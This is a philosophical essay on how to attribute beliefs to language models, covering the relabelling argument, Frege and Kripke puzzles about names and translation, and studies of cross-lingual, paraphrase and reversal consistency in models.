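Even if attribution requires some rationality, at least enough order to make prediction possible, on Fodor's view this settles very little about what the system believes. Rationality constrains how attitudes relate to one another and to action, but something else gives them their contents. Fodor and Lepore do not put it this way in their chapter, and the argument below is a reconstruction from Fodor's account of thinking.

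That account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, draws on Alan Turing's work on computing machines. A machine can derive "q" from "p" and "if p then q" by responding only to the symbols' shapes, not their meanings, and still never go from truths to a falsehood. Fodor thought that rational thinking works like this. If so, a thinker's inferences could all be faultless without settling what any of them is about.

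Suppose a subject has a credence of 0.7 that it is raining and 0.3 that it is not. These credences are coherent because neither is negative and they add up to 1. They are still coherent if we swap the contents, so that the subject has a credence of 0.3 that it is raining and 0.7 that it is not. Similarly, an argument of the form "p; if p then q; so q" stays valid under any uniform exchange of contents. For example, "It is raining; if it is raining, the match is off; so the match is off" is valid, and it stays valid if we replace "it is raining" with "it is Tuesday" throughout.

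The general proof is short. Treat a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Let π be any one-to-one exchange of situations, and write π(A) for the set we get by applying the exchange to every situation in A. Wherever the first interpretation gives a state the content A, the second gives it the content π(A). Proposition A entails B when every situation in A is also in B, and in that case every situation in π(A) is also in π(B). The converse holds as well, so the exchange preserves every entailment and every contradiction. Credences carry over by the rule

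C*(π(A)) = C(A),

where C is the original assignment and C* the new one. Since the exchange turns non-overlapping sets into non-overlapping sets, and leaves the set of all situations as it was, C* obeys the laws of probability exactly when C does. No test of coherence or closure can distinguish the two interpretations.

The truth principle does better, because an exchange can turn true beliefs into false ones. But some exchanges don't. Suppose the day is both wet and windy, and we exchange the situation "wet and calm" with "dry and windy", leaving the other two combinations alone. The belief that it is raining becomes the belief that it is windy, and vice versa. The actual situation is not one of the two exchanged, so every belief keeps its truth value. An interpreter who had only the truth, coherence and closure principles could not tell which of the two beliefs the subject had.

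An interpreter who exchanges the contents of a subject's beliefs can keep the subject's actions equally rational by exchanging the contents of desires as well. Taking an umbrella, for example, need not show that somebody thinks it is raining. The closest published version of this relabelling argument, in Lewis's *New Work*, makes the point precise. Lewis imagines interpreting a subject with two functions. C assigns a probability to each possible world before any evidence comes in, and V assigns each world a number for how desirable the subject finds it. The pair fits the subject if, after any course of evidence, the subject does what C and V together rank at least as high as any alternative. Lewis calls two worlds equivalent if the subject's evidence and behaviour are the same in both, and he shows that an interpreter can interchange equivalent worlds without spoiling the fit.

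For example, suppose that in one world everything the subject never observes is ordinary, and that in another, equivalent world it is horrendously nasty. A sensible interpretation might give the ordinary world a probability of 0.69 and a value of 10, and the nasty one a probability of 0.01 and a value of −100. If these are the only two worlds in their class, the total probability of the class is 0.70 and its expected value is

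(0.69 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100)) / 0.70 ≈ 8.4.

We can now swap the two worlds' numbers, giving the nasty world 0.69 and 10 and the ordinary one 0.01 and −100. Neither total changes, and fit depends only on those totals. The subject now counts as believing that everything out of sight is probably vile, and as being quite happy about it. If fit is the only requirement, no evidence or behaviour could show that this attribution is wrong.

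### What fixes content on Fodor's view

Fodor's own answer was that contents come from causal and informational links between the mind and the world. A thought is about rain because of its connection with rain, whatever other thoughts it leads to. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment illustrates how contents can differ between thinkers who make the same inferences. Everyone on Earth has an atom-for-atom replica on a distant planet, where the liquid in the rivers looks just like water but is a different compound, XYZ. You and your replica make all the same inferences, but your beliefs are about water and your replica's are about XYZ. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, explain that Fodor accepted this for contents as we ordinarily describe them, at least for the sake of argument. For scientific purposes he proposed a "narrow" content that you and your replica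 share. But narrow content is only a rule for getting from a thinker's surroundings to an ordinary content, so the surroundings still have to contribute something.

A causal theory deals with the wet and windy day easily. If rain sets off the state when the air is still, and wind does not set it off when the weather is dry, the state is about rain. But thoughts have too many causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs cause thoughts of a dog, but so may a blow to the head, so the theory must explain why the thought is about dogs and not about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head. Fodor proposed that the thought is about dogs because blows to the head would not produce it if dogs didn't, whereas dogs would still produce it if blows to the head didn't. Philosophers dispute whether this works, but no part of it requires the thinker to be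 rational.

### Stich and Dennett

Stich proposed keeping most of Dennett's approach but dropping the ideal of rationality. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, a customer following Dennett's procedure would first look for an odd belief (perhaps the boy thinks quarters are worth 23 cents) or an odd desire (perhaps he is a cheat). Stich says that nobody does this, and that we assume the boy isn't good at sums yet. On his "derationalized" account, to say that someone believes p is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert p sincerely. Since we know that we make mistakes, comparing others with ourselves lets us attribute mistakes to them too.

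This explains why some errors unsettle us more than others. Stich imagines another employee, Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says he knew the rule, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We can't imagine failing in that way ourselves, so we suspect a hidden motive, and if there is none, we become less sure what he believed. Many of a language model's errors, such as citing a trial that never took place, are like Otto's. On Stich's account, we should expect such errors to make it hard to attribute beliefs to the model, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than a person would.

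Stich's account of how much rationality is needed is more believable than closure, but it does not by itself escape the relabelling argument. One of his measures of similarity is the pattern of inferences surrounding a belief, and relabelling preserves that pattern exactly. He also needs the subject's state to resemble ours in some other way, such as in what usually causes it. Fodor and Lepore raise another objection to accounts that define belief by what the interpreter would say. A three-year-old who hears her father talk about the analytic/synthetic distinction may think, correctly, that he has beliefs about it that she couldn't express. If his beliefs are defined by what she would say, her thought is a contradiction. It would be equally awkward to rule out in advance that a model has beliefs its users can't put into words.

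In "Making Sense of Ourselves", his reply to Stich, Dennett denied that by rationality he had meant perfect consistency or closure. In other essays he gave two reasons for keeping a norm of rationality. The first was that writing a permitted level of error into the theory of belief would be like adding a rule of chess that allows up to k illegal moves in a game. The second was that, although people learn a great deal about one another's quirks from experience, they add this knowledge to an underlying framework of norms. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because a rule of chess determines which games are legal, whereas predicting that a player will err in 13 per cent of positions does not make those errors permissible.

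Dennett's reply to the relabelling argument would be stronger, because he never relied on coherence alone. *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner 1997) quotes his comparison of beliefs with chemical valence. We can define an element's valence only by reference to the valences of other elements, but the whole interlocking system of attributions yields predictions that we can test. This alone doesn't answer the argument, because a uniform exchange of beliefs leaves the system's structure unchanged, and if desires are exchanged too, the predictions also stay the same. But Dennett's interpreter also starts from what a creature ought to believe and want. A creature that has been standing in still, wet air ought to believe that it is raining. A creature with a normal body ought not to be pleased that everything out of sight is vile. These norms exclude both examples by bringing in the creature's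 surroundings and needs, and Fodor could say that this concedes his point.

Appealing to needs is also a less secure way to work out what a language model desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that with animals we can usually assume the drives to feed, flee, fight and mate, and infer beliefs from what they do. Which drives to attribute to a language model, if any, is contested. The interpreter then has to guess at desires and beliefs together, which leaves more room to offset a change in one with a change in the other.

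### Davidson and Lewis

Donald Davidson's version of the rationality assumption is the principle of charity. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* opens with Davidson's statement that to make sense of other people, even at their most aberrant, we must find "a great deal of reason and truth in them". If charity required only reason, Davidson's account would be as vulnerable to relabelling as any other. But he also held that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever typically causes it. If a speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, and not when it is merely windy, an interpreter should take the speaker to believe that it is raining. Register (2006), in *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism*, therefore reads Davidson's views as implying externalism, the view that the contents of beliefs depend partly on things outside the believer.

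So Davidson escapes the argument for beliefs about what the speaker can see and hear. He uses the same resource as Fodor, but they still disagree about whether an interpreter belongs in the account of what belief is. For beliefs about things the speaker never encounters, Davidson has to rely on their connections with the anchored beliefs. Those connections rule out many exchanges, since someone who believes that rain on distant planets would fill rivers there is using the same concept of rain. But they still allow an exchange between Lewis's two equivalent worlds, because these differ only in what the subject never observes.

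Lewis asked for less rationality than either Dennett or Davidson is usually taken to require. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) collects passages in which Lewis denied that a believer must be an ideally rational calculator. Lewis thought that in everyday psychology we credit people with a "modicum" of rationality, enough to make them more rational than irrational overall. He also regarded contents as labels we attach to states to track their causes and effects, much as we use numbers to track temperatures, even though a temperature of 20 degrees does not represent the number 20. On this view, some changes of label would be harmless, but exchanging equivalent worlds would not be, since Lewis himself called the results perverse.

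Lewis's remedy was to look at what beliefs are about. Some properties, which he called natural, mark real divisions in the world, while others group things arbitrarily. The standard example of an arbitrary property is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Lewis held that if two interpretations do equally well otherwise, the one that assigns the more natural properties is correct. The same preference applies to things. In his example, the word "Bruce" refers to a cat rather than to the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind it, partly because the cat is a much more natural candidate.

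Hilary Putnam objected that any such restriction is just more theory. If we say that our words refer to natural properties, someone can reinterpret the word "natural" along with the rest. Lewis answered that the interpretation has to conform to the restriction, whether or not the speaker states or believes it. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this answer wholly persuasive.

Naturalness excludes perverse interpretations that fit alone would allow, but it can't always settle what a belief is about. Rain is no more natural than wind, so an interpreter who wants to tell a belief about one from a belief about the other still needs the evidence that produces them, which Lewis included under fit. And if a subject has never encountered either of two equally natural substances, and has exactly matching beliefs about both, naturalness can't determine which beliefs are about which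 substance. Stalnaker is also unsure whether the proposal, which was worked out for the words of a language, can be extended to thoughts without assuming that thoughts are sentences. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* disputes the usual reading of the role Lewis gave naturalness.

### What coherent answers from a model establish

Each of these replies answers the relabelling argument to the extent that it brings in something besides coherence, whether causes, surroundings, needs or the nature of the things the beliefs are about. Researchers who test language models often have only coherence to go on. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that amantadine is safe for a certain patient and 0.3 that it is not, and draws the right conclusions from both. This is evidence that the model has states related to one another as beliefs are. But the tester has only assumed that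 they are beliefs about safety, because the tester wrote the word "safe" in the questions.

Suppose we train the same network on two copies of a large collection of text, the second of which has "rain" and "wind" swapped throughout. We keep the training the same, except that we also swap the two words' entries in the second model's starting weights. The two models will then perform the same calculations and differ only in which word goes in and comes out. If one passes a test of coherence, the other will pass it too once the tester swaps the two words in the questions. But the second model writes "wind" where the people who wrote the original text, looking out at the weather, wrote "rain".

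A tester would soon notice that the second model believes wind fills gutters. The truth principle rules out this exchange, and it will rule out most crude ones in a system that produces so many claims. Subtler exchanges are a greater danger. For example, the model's 0.7 might reflect how safe amantadine is, or how favourably people write about it. "Favourably described" and "not favourably described" exclude each other just as "safe" and "unsafe" do, so the probabilities add up either way. Most drugs that people describe favourably are also fairly safe, so the truth principle won't often separate the two readings.

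Asking the model to define "safe" doesn't settle what it means by the word, because the definition is more text that an interpreter can also relabel. Putnam's objection applies here, though not to Lewis, because the tester is relying on what the system says about its own words. A more useful test is a case in which the two contents would lead to different advice. A tester could praise an invented drug and add a table of the patients it harmed, without using the word "safe" or any synonym. If the model advises against the drug, and does so more firmly as the numbers in the table get worse, its state is tracking the harm rather than the praise.

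With people, much of this evidence comes from what they do. Someone who calls a mushroom safe and then eats it has given evidence in both words and action. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that models used purely for conversation have no strong distinction between acting and communicating. If a tester asks such a model to choose a treatment, its choice is more text that the tester has to interpret. A model that can place an order with a pharmacy is easier to interpret, because whether the drug arrives doesn't depend on how the tester reads the model's words.

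*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that Fodor's own conditions already favour some systems of this kind. According to Jones and colleagues, Fodor requires a psychology to posit states that can be true or false and that have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of those states. *AI Wellbeing* finds it hard to deny that "language agents", systems whose beliefs and desires take the form of natural-language sentences, meet these conditions, and it describes English as their language of thought.

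The relabelling argument raises a doubt about the first condition. If an agent fetches a key because it has stored the sentence "the door is locked", the sentence has caused the behaviour, and everyday psychology describes the episode well. But readers take the sentence to be about a door because English speakers use "door" for doors. To decide whether it is also about a door in the agent's own thinking, Fodor would look for a connection with doors, such as a camera or sensor that leads the agent to write the sentence when a door is locked and delete it when somebody opens the door.

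## How to decide what exactly is believed

Even if a camera connects an agent's word "door" with doors, someone still has to decide whether "the door is locked" and "nobody can open the door without the key" express one belief or two. Philosophers have proposed several rules for counting beliefs, but each gives implausible counts in some cases.

### Names and translations

The simplest rule counts two beliefs as the same if they attribute the same property to the same thing. Gottlob Frege's best-known counterexample concerns the planet Venus, which the Greeks called Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning. Someone who doesn't know that both names refer to Venus can believe that Hesperus is a planet and deny that Phosphorus is one. Similarly, a traveller who doesn't know that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the American and British names for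 the same painkiller may sincerely say that the first is safe and the second isn't.

Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, uses the novelist Romain Gary, who also published under the name Ajar, to explain an argument of Frege's. If "Romain Gary had a moustache" and "Ajar had a moustache" expressed the same proposition, François would believe both or neither. But if François doesn't know that Gary was Ajar, he may accept the first sentence and reject the second. So the sentences express different propositions. Frege concluded that a name contributes to a proposition a "mode of presentation", a way of thinking about its bearer, and not just the bearer. His argument threatens the view that *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* calls Russellianism, on which a belief report relates a thinker only to what the words after "that" refer to.

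Nathan Salmon defends the simple rule by arguing that François believes that Ajar had a moustache, but just doesn't recognise the proposition when it is expressed using that name. Jacob objects that ordinary speakers would then be wrong to deny such reports, and that Salmon doesn't justify attributing this error to them. Salmon's reports are also unhelpful for prediction, because anyone who hears that François believes that Ajar had a moustache will expect him to say so, when he will actually say the opposite.

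We could instead count beliefs by the sentences a person accepts, treating a sentence and its translation as one. Saul Kripke's story of Pierre is a problem for this rule. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city called Londres, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a shabby part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and rejects the sentence "London is pretty". He never learns that Londres is London, so he still accepts the French sentence.

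Kripke relied on two principles that seem plausible. If a competent speaker sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence, the speaker believes what it expresses. And if a sentence is true, so is its translation. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it isn't. Yet he has made no mistake in logic, and he couldn't discover the conflict just by thinking. We also can't say that he doesn't understand the word "London", because, as Kripke points out in a passage quoted in *Puzzling Pierre*, he knows as much English and local geography as his neighbours do. Kripke's second case doesn't involve translation. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a statesman called Paderewski, doesn't realise that they are the same man, and both accepts and rejects "Paderewski had musical talent".

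One popular reply, according to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, is that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* explains David Lewis's less obvious reply: both reports about Pierre are true, but Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor the proposition that it isn't. Roughly, Pierre believes that the city he heard about as "Londres" is pretty and that the city he lives in is not, and those beliefs are compatible. If Lewis is right, we can't count someone's beliefs by counting the true reports of them.

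Researchers who compare a language model's answers in two languages usually rely on both of Kripke's principles, treating the answer as what the model believes and the translated question as the same question. A disagreement between the answers could therefore be a case like Pierre's rather than a logical error. But this explanation is weaker for a model, which has probably processed plenty of text in which people translate "Londres" as "London".

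### Replicas, similarity and holism

Under another rule, two believers have the same belief if they are in the same internal state and it leads them to think and do the same things. Putnam's Twin Earth is a counterexample, because replicas in the same internal state have beliefs about different liquids. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) recalls arguing from such cases that a scientific psychology should use only states that replicas share, and therefore should not use ordinary beliefs at all.

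This kind of case is less far-fetched with language models. Two hospitals could run exact copies of a model and give them identical records for "patient 12". The copies would be in the same internal state. But if both reported that patient 12 is allergic to penicillin, one could be right and the other wrong, because they would be reporting on different patients.

On Stich's own account, we attribute a belief by comparing someone's state with the one that would lead us to say the same thing. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter from 1983, he describes three ways in which two belief states can be similar. They may interact in similar ways with perception, other mental states and behaviour, they may occur among similar beliefs, or the words that express them may refer to the same things. Which kind of similarity matters most depends on why we are asking, so the account implies that no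 fixed rule could work.

Young Alice can recite "E = mc²" but knows almost no physics. Quiz show producers who want to keep her from winning the grand prize would say that she knows the equation, and would ask her something else. If she instead had to solve a problem with it, we would deny that she believes it. Mrs T, who is losing her memory, still says that McKinley was assassinated but has lost her related beliefs. Most of us would hesitate to say that she still believes it. Stich then imagines that she can stop her husband's electric shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She runs to the red button, and it now seems natural to say that she does this because she believes he was assassinated, even though her state is the same in both stories. These cases are evidence against any rule that draws the line between believing and not believing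 in the same place for every purpose.

Holism is a reason not to identify a belief by its connections with other beliefs. As Jacob reports, Fodor calls a proposition an "epistemic liaison" of a belief if the believer takes its truth to be relevant to whether the belief is true. Holism says that all of a belief's liaisons together determine its content. Since people nearly always differ about what is relevant to what, no two people would ever share a belief, and one person would hardly ever keep the same belief from one day to the next. We could try to count only the connections that matter to meaning, but Fodor doubted that anyone could separate these from the rest in a principled way.

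If holism is true, a single new document in the context window could change the content of everything a language model believes. A model that called amantadine safe before receiving the document and dangerous afterwards would not have reversed itself, because the two answers would express beliefs about slightly different things, and any test of stability would be pointless. Fodor rejected holism for other reasons. According to Jacob's *Coping with informational atomism* (2020), he thought that it led towards relativism and threatened the laws of psychology, which apply to many people only if they can share beliefs.

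### Fodor's four-place relation

Fodor wanted to keep the simple rule that content is reference and still explain why François accepts one sentence about Gary and rejects the other. In "Substitution Arguments and the Individuation of Beliefs", he treated believing as a relation between four things: a believer, a mental symbol, that symbol's functional role (what it does in the believer's reasoning), and a content. Since content is only one of the four, a person can be in two different belief states with the same content.

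Let B(x, p, v, r) mean that person x believes content p by means of a symbol v with role r. On Jacob's reading, a belief report can be more or less specific. The least specific kind claims only that there is some symbol and some role:

∃v ∃r B(François, p, v, r).

It makes no difference to this report whether we call the novelist Gary or Ajar. A more specific report also identifies the symbol:

∃r B(François, p, s, r),

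where s is a symbol in François's head that corresponds to the words of the report. This is true if the words are "Romain Gary had a moustache" and false if they are "Ajar had a moustache". Pierre, similarly, would have one symbol with the content that London is pretty and another with the content that it isn't. His reasoning responds to the form of the symbols, and nothing in their form shows that they are about the same city.

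Fodor said that how closely the report has to match the symbol depends on the task and on "slippery" pragmatic factors. So although he had a fixed rule for contents, his view of the more specific reports is close to Stich's.

Jacob's objection concerns the functional role. Suppose two people see a bull charging at them. One runs, but the other stays put because he wants to go to heaven and believes that anyone trampled by a bull goes straight there. On Fodor's view, their beliefs about the bull can have the same content and even the same type of symbol, and differ only in functional role. But if the role helps to cause behaviour, then a symbol's causal powers don't come from its form alone, though Fodor's theory of mental processes required that they do. And if the role is part of the content, then content is more than reference, and Fodor has to soften his rejection of holism.

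The first option seems to have fewer drawbacks. A computer's processor responds only to the form of an instruction, but the same instruction can have different effects in two programs because it interacts with different instructions in each. Jacob himself suggests that Fodor could distinguish a narrow causal role, due to a symbol's form, from a wide one that also depends on the believer's other beliefs. Fodor could then say that the two people share a belief in one sense but not in the other. Anyone who wants to count beliefs must still say which sense they are using.

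### Translation, paraphrase and reversal

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English and seven other languages. They compared the scores each model gave to the words for "true" and "false" instead of sampling an answer, so chance variation between runs can't explain the results. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, it misjudged an average of 15.7% in another language, ranging from 9.7% for Qwen-32B to 28.5% for Mistral-7B. Translation errors may have caused some of these misjudgments, since the researchers took the translations from an existing dataset and didn't review them.

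Accuracy alone produces some agreement between languages, so a figure like this is easy to misread. The models were right about 72.7% of the claims outside English. If their errors in different languages were independent, that rate would be about the same for the claims they got right in English, but it was 84.3%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) addresses this by sorting pairs of answers into those where both are right, one is right or both are wrong, and comparing consistency within each group. Pairs of wrong answers are particularly informative, because a model could have learned a correct answer separately from text in each language, while the same unusual mistake in both suggests a common source.

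Newer models can be much more consistent. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave models the same yes-or-no political votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Mistral did so on only 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. These are policy questions, so the results show how stable a model's positions are across languages, not whether it retains the same facts.

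Testing only whether a model affirms true statements can miss differences between languages. *SWORD* (2026) also tests whether models reject distorted versions of facts. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo did worse in Asian languages, with a larger drop on shuffled statements than on the originals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 showed no such gap. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) used open questions, drew ten answers at each of two temperatures, and compared how often each answer came up in each language. This design can distinguish a model that completely reverses its answer in French from one that gives the same answer slightly less often.

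Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked that paraphrased questions were equivalent without using the answers. GPT-4.1-mini reworded factual and mathematical questions, and the researchers discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that both versions asked for the same information and a second model found that each entailed the other. They then tested 13 models with random sampling turned off. GPT-4.1's answers received conflicting grades across wordings for 29.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and for 7.7% of those in MATH-500. The highest figure was nearly 48%, for a very small model doing school arithmetic. These conflicts barely affected GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on SimpleQA because its gains and losses cancelled out. It got 38.3% of the original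 questions right, and its majority answers across wordings were right 38.4% of the time.

Not all of these conflicts are contradictions. On the factual questions, a model also received conflicting grades if it answered one wording and declined to answer another. Some paraphrases may not have been equivalent either, since human annotators reached only 92% to 98% agreement on about 1,250 pairs. If 2% of paraphrases were faulty, about one in ten sets of five would contain a faulty one, and if 8% were faulty, about one in three would. However, stricter checks left the conclusions unchanged. Even with sampling turned off, a model that gives two answers almost equal probability could switch from one to the other after nearly any change to the text.

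*Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests that a model which answers the original question correctly and a paraphrase incorrectly may know the answer but fail to respond stably. Faghih and colleagues draw a similar conclusion when at least one wording gets a correct answer. This inference is reasonable when a question has thousands of possible answers, but much weaker when it has only a few, because each new wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

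People, too, sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to reworded questions about values roughly 85% of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. So a model can be more consistent than people about values while still changing its answers to factual questions.

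Reversed questions raise a different problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn from training text that Alice's husband is Bob but can't say who Bob's wife is, a failure that Berglund and colleagues had earlier named the "reversal curse". A model with a billion parameters almost never answered reversed questions correctly when it trained only on the forward statements. With the researchers' additional training data, it succeeded half the time.

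The two statements about Alice and Bob are true in the same circumstances. If they count as one belief, the model both has it and lacks it, and if they count as two, the model has one and has failed to infer the other. The failure may also depend on how the question is asked. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that models that can't produce the reversed fact may still pick it out in a multiple-choice question. Testers also need to check that the reversed statement follows from the original, because swapping A and B doesn't always give one that does, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). For example, "Alice is a doctor" doesn't imply that a doctor is always Alice, so a model that doesn't infer this has made no mistake.

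### A fact affirmed in English and denied in French

Suppose a model says yes when an American asks "Can an overdose of acetaminophen damage the liver?" and no when someone in France asks "Une surdose de paracétamol peut-elle endommager le foie ?" Both questions are about the same drug and the same danger. The model answers this way every time, so random sampling can't explain the difference. There are at least four ways to describe what the model believes.

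If a model says in one language that an overdose can damage the liver and in another that it can't, it may have contradictory beliefs. This interpretation takes both answers at face value, but doesn't explain why each belief appears only in one language.

Or the model may resemble Kripke's Pierre and have two beliefs about the drug under different modes of presentation. It would think of the drug as "acetaminophen" and as "paracétamol" without recognizing that they are the same drug.

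The third description divides the model's information into fragments. Robert Stalnaker proposed in *Inquiry* that a person can have several separate systems of belief, each internally consistent and guiding behaviour in different situations. Lewis, for example, had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different pairs of these beliefs on different occasions and so never noticed the conflict. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed the idea by specifying what information a person can access for which purposes. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one. The reversal curse looks much like this. In the drug case, the simplest version is that the model uses one fragment to answer questions in English and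 another to answer questions in French.

Finally, there may be no definite answer to whether the model believes that an overdose can damage the liver. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having most of a characteristic set of dispositions to act, speak and react. He calls having only some of them "in-between believing". For example, a man has read that a bridge is closed, and would say so if asked, but absent-mindedly drives towards it the next morning. It would be inaccurate to say simply that he believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. Jenson (2015) goes further and argues that if independent ways of measuring something give sufficiently different results, the thing doesn't exist. On that view, widespread conflicts between what people say and what they do are evidence against the existence of belief in general.

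We can test these descriptions by mixing the languages. One question is in French but calls the drug "acetaminophen", and the other is in English but calls it "paracétamol".

| Description | French question with "acetaminophen" | English question with "paracétamol" |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory beliefs | Yes or no, depending on which belief is stronger | The same answer as to the other mixed question |
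| Two modes of presentation | Yes | No |
| A fragment for each language | No | Yes |
| No determinate belief | No settled answer | No settled answer |

Some of these predictions rely on assumptions that the original ideas don't include. For example, the idea of contradictory beliefs doesn't imply that the stronger one determines the answer, and without that assumption either answer would fit. The fragments could also depend on something other than language, such as whether the user wants a one-word answer or a leaflet. Schwitzgebel's view allows for a mixture of dispositions that follows a strict pattern, so a clear result in either middle row would not refute it. But calling the case "in between" would then be less informative than describing the pattern.

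Another test is to tell the model that acetaminophen and paracétamol are the same drug. Pierre would see his mistake as soon as he learned that Londres is London. If the model's conflict also comes from not knowing that two names refer to the same thing, this information should remove it. If the conflict comes from separate fragments for each language, the information may not help much, though putting the English and French questions side by side might.

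There is some evidence for both middle descriptions. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested 12 models in 17 languages, including English and French. Ahmad and colleagues report that putting the subject's English name into questions in other languages made the answers more consistent. We'd expect this if the model's answers follow the name. But the English name might also make the model process the whole question more like an English one. Asking the question in English with a French name would help to separate these explanations.

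Ahmad and colleagues' experiment is evidence of a difference between whole languages. For each language, they shifted and rotated the model's internal activations at up to three layers to line them up with those for English. They fitted this correction on 750 claims and tested it on the other 750, without changing the model's weights. It reduced the share of correct English judgements that went wrong in translation from 15.7% to 12.3%. The smallest Llama model improved most on Arabic, where its chance of scoring a random true claim above a random false one rose from 0.523, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.841. The same correction was used for every claim in a language, whatever names the claim contained, so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. The result also suggests that the model may have had the information in Arabic but failed to express it, a possibility that none of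 the four descriptions captures. That can't explain everything either, because a simple classifier trained on the activations was also slightly worse at detecting truth outside English.

A model's belief fragments could also correspond to different tasks. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models to give consistent answers about 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that most increased consistency did not carry over to free-form answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tests for such differences by asking a question on its own and then as part of a longer request. Its alignment score compares only whether the two answers are correct, so two different wrong answers count as aligned, and the score can miss a change from one false belief to another.

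### Choosing the grain

The number of beliefs we attribute to a model depends on how finely we distinguish their contents. If we distinguish them coarsely, questions with the same truth conditions concern the same belief, so a model that answers differently about acetaminophen and paracétamol is inconsistent. If we distinguish them so finely that every wording concerns a separate belief, answers to different wordings can't conflict, and a model that answered at random would pass a consistency test as easily as one that knew the subject.

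The bit-counting test from Dennett's "Real Patterns" gives a reason not to attribute a separate belief for every wording of a claim. Suppose a model is asked about 1,000 claims in both English and French, and its answers disagree on 15.7% of them. Attributing a separate belief for each wording takes 2,000 bits, the same as listing all the answers. Attributing one belief per claim, matching the English answer, takes 1,000 bits, plus about 627 to record where the French answers differ. The second description is better because it is shorter, even though it makes the model look inconsistent. Distinguishing between wordings only for some claims could be better still. If a 50-bit rule about drug names left unexplained disagreements on only 10% of the claims, the total would fall from 1,627 bits to about 1,519.

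Someone who searches the answers long enough will probably find such a rule, even if it fits them only by coincidence. To avoid this, the tester should write down in advance what makes two questions the same, including how to treat names, translations and reversals. Whoever applies the rule should see only the questions. Faghih and colleagues' equivalence checks meet this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini both judged the paraphrases and took the test. *Illusions of Confidence* (2026) has a written rule that paraphrases must keep the question's truth conditions, add no sub-questions, and keep the key name in the answer in the same form. Its paraphrases therefore never change an answer from "Hesperus" to "Phosphorus". This avoids one of Frege's problems, but it doesn't test whether the model knows that both names refer to the same planet.

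If the answers suggest a finer distinction, the tester can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new questions. For example, a tester who suspects that the model's answers depend on which name is used for a drug should predict, before asking, how it will answer about epinephrine and adrenaline, which are also two names for one drug. How fine the distinctions should be also depends on what the attribution is for. A researcher looking for the cause of the error may need to distinguish the two names for the painkiller. For warning patients about an overdose, the two questions should count as one, because a patient in Lyon who has taken too many tablets needs the same warning as one in Boston.

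## How to decide whose belief it is

Suppose two patients ask the same model at the same moment, in the same words, whether amantadine is worth trying for fatigue, and one gets a yes and the other a no. If the belief belongs to the model, the model has contradicted itself, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two believers merely disagree.

The choice of bearer also affects what a test can show. Suppose 1,000 patients each ask the question once, and 700 hear yes. If there is one bearer, it looks hesitant or inconsistent. If each conversation has its own bearer, the same answers could come from 700 firm believers and 300 firm disbelievers. We couldn't judge how consistent any of them is, because each has answered only once. To find out, the tester would have to ask several related questions within each conversation.

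### The model and the hardware

The simplest candidate is the model itself, the mathematical function that its architecture and weights define. This is what people usually mean when they say "GPT-4o believes" something, and some attributions to models hold up fairly well. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) gives the example of the Claude models' support for animal welfare, which seems to persist across conversations, but thinks such lasting preferences are rare.

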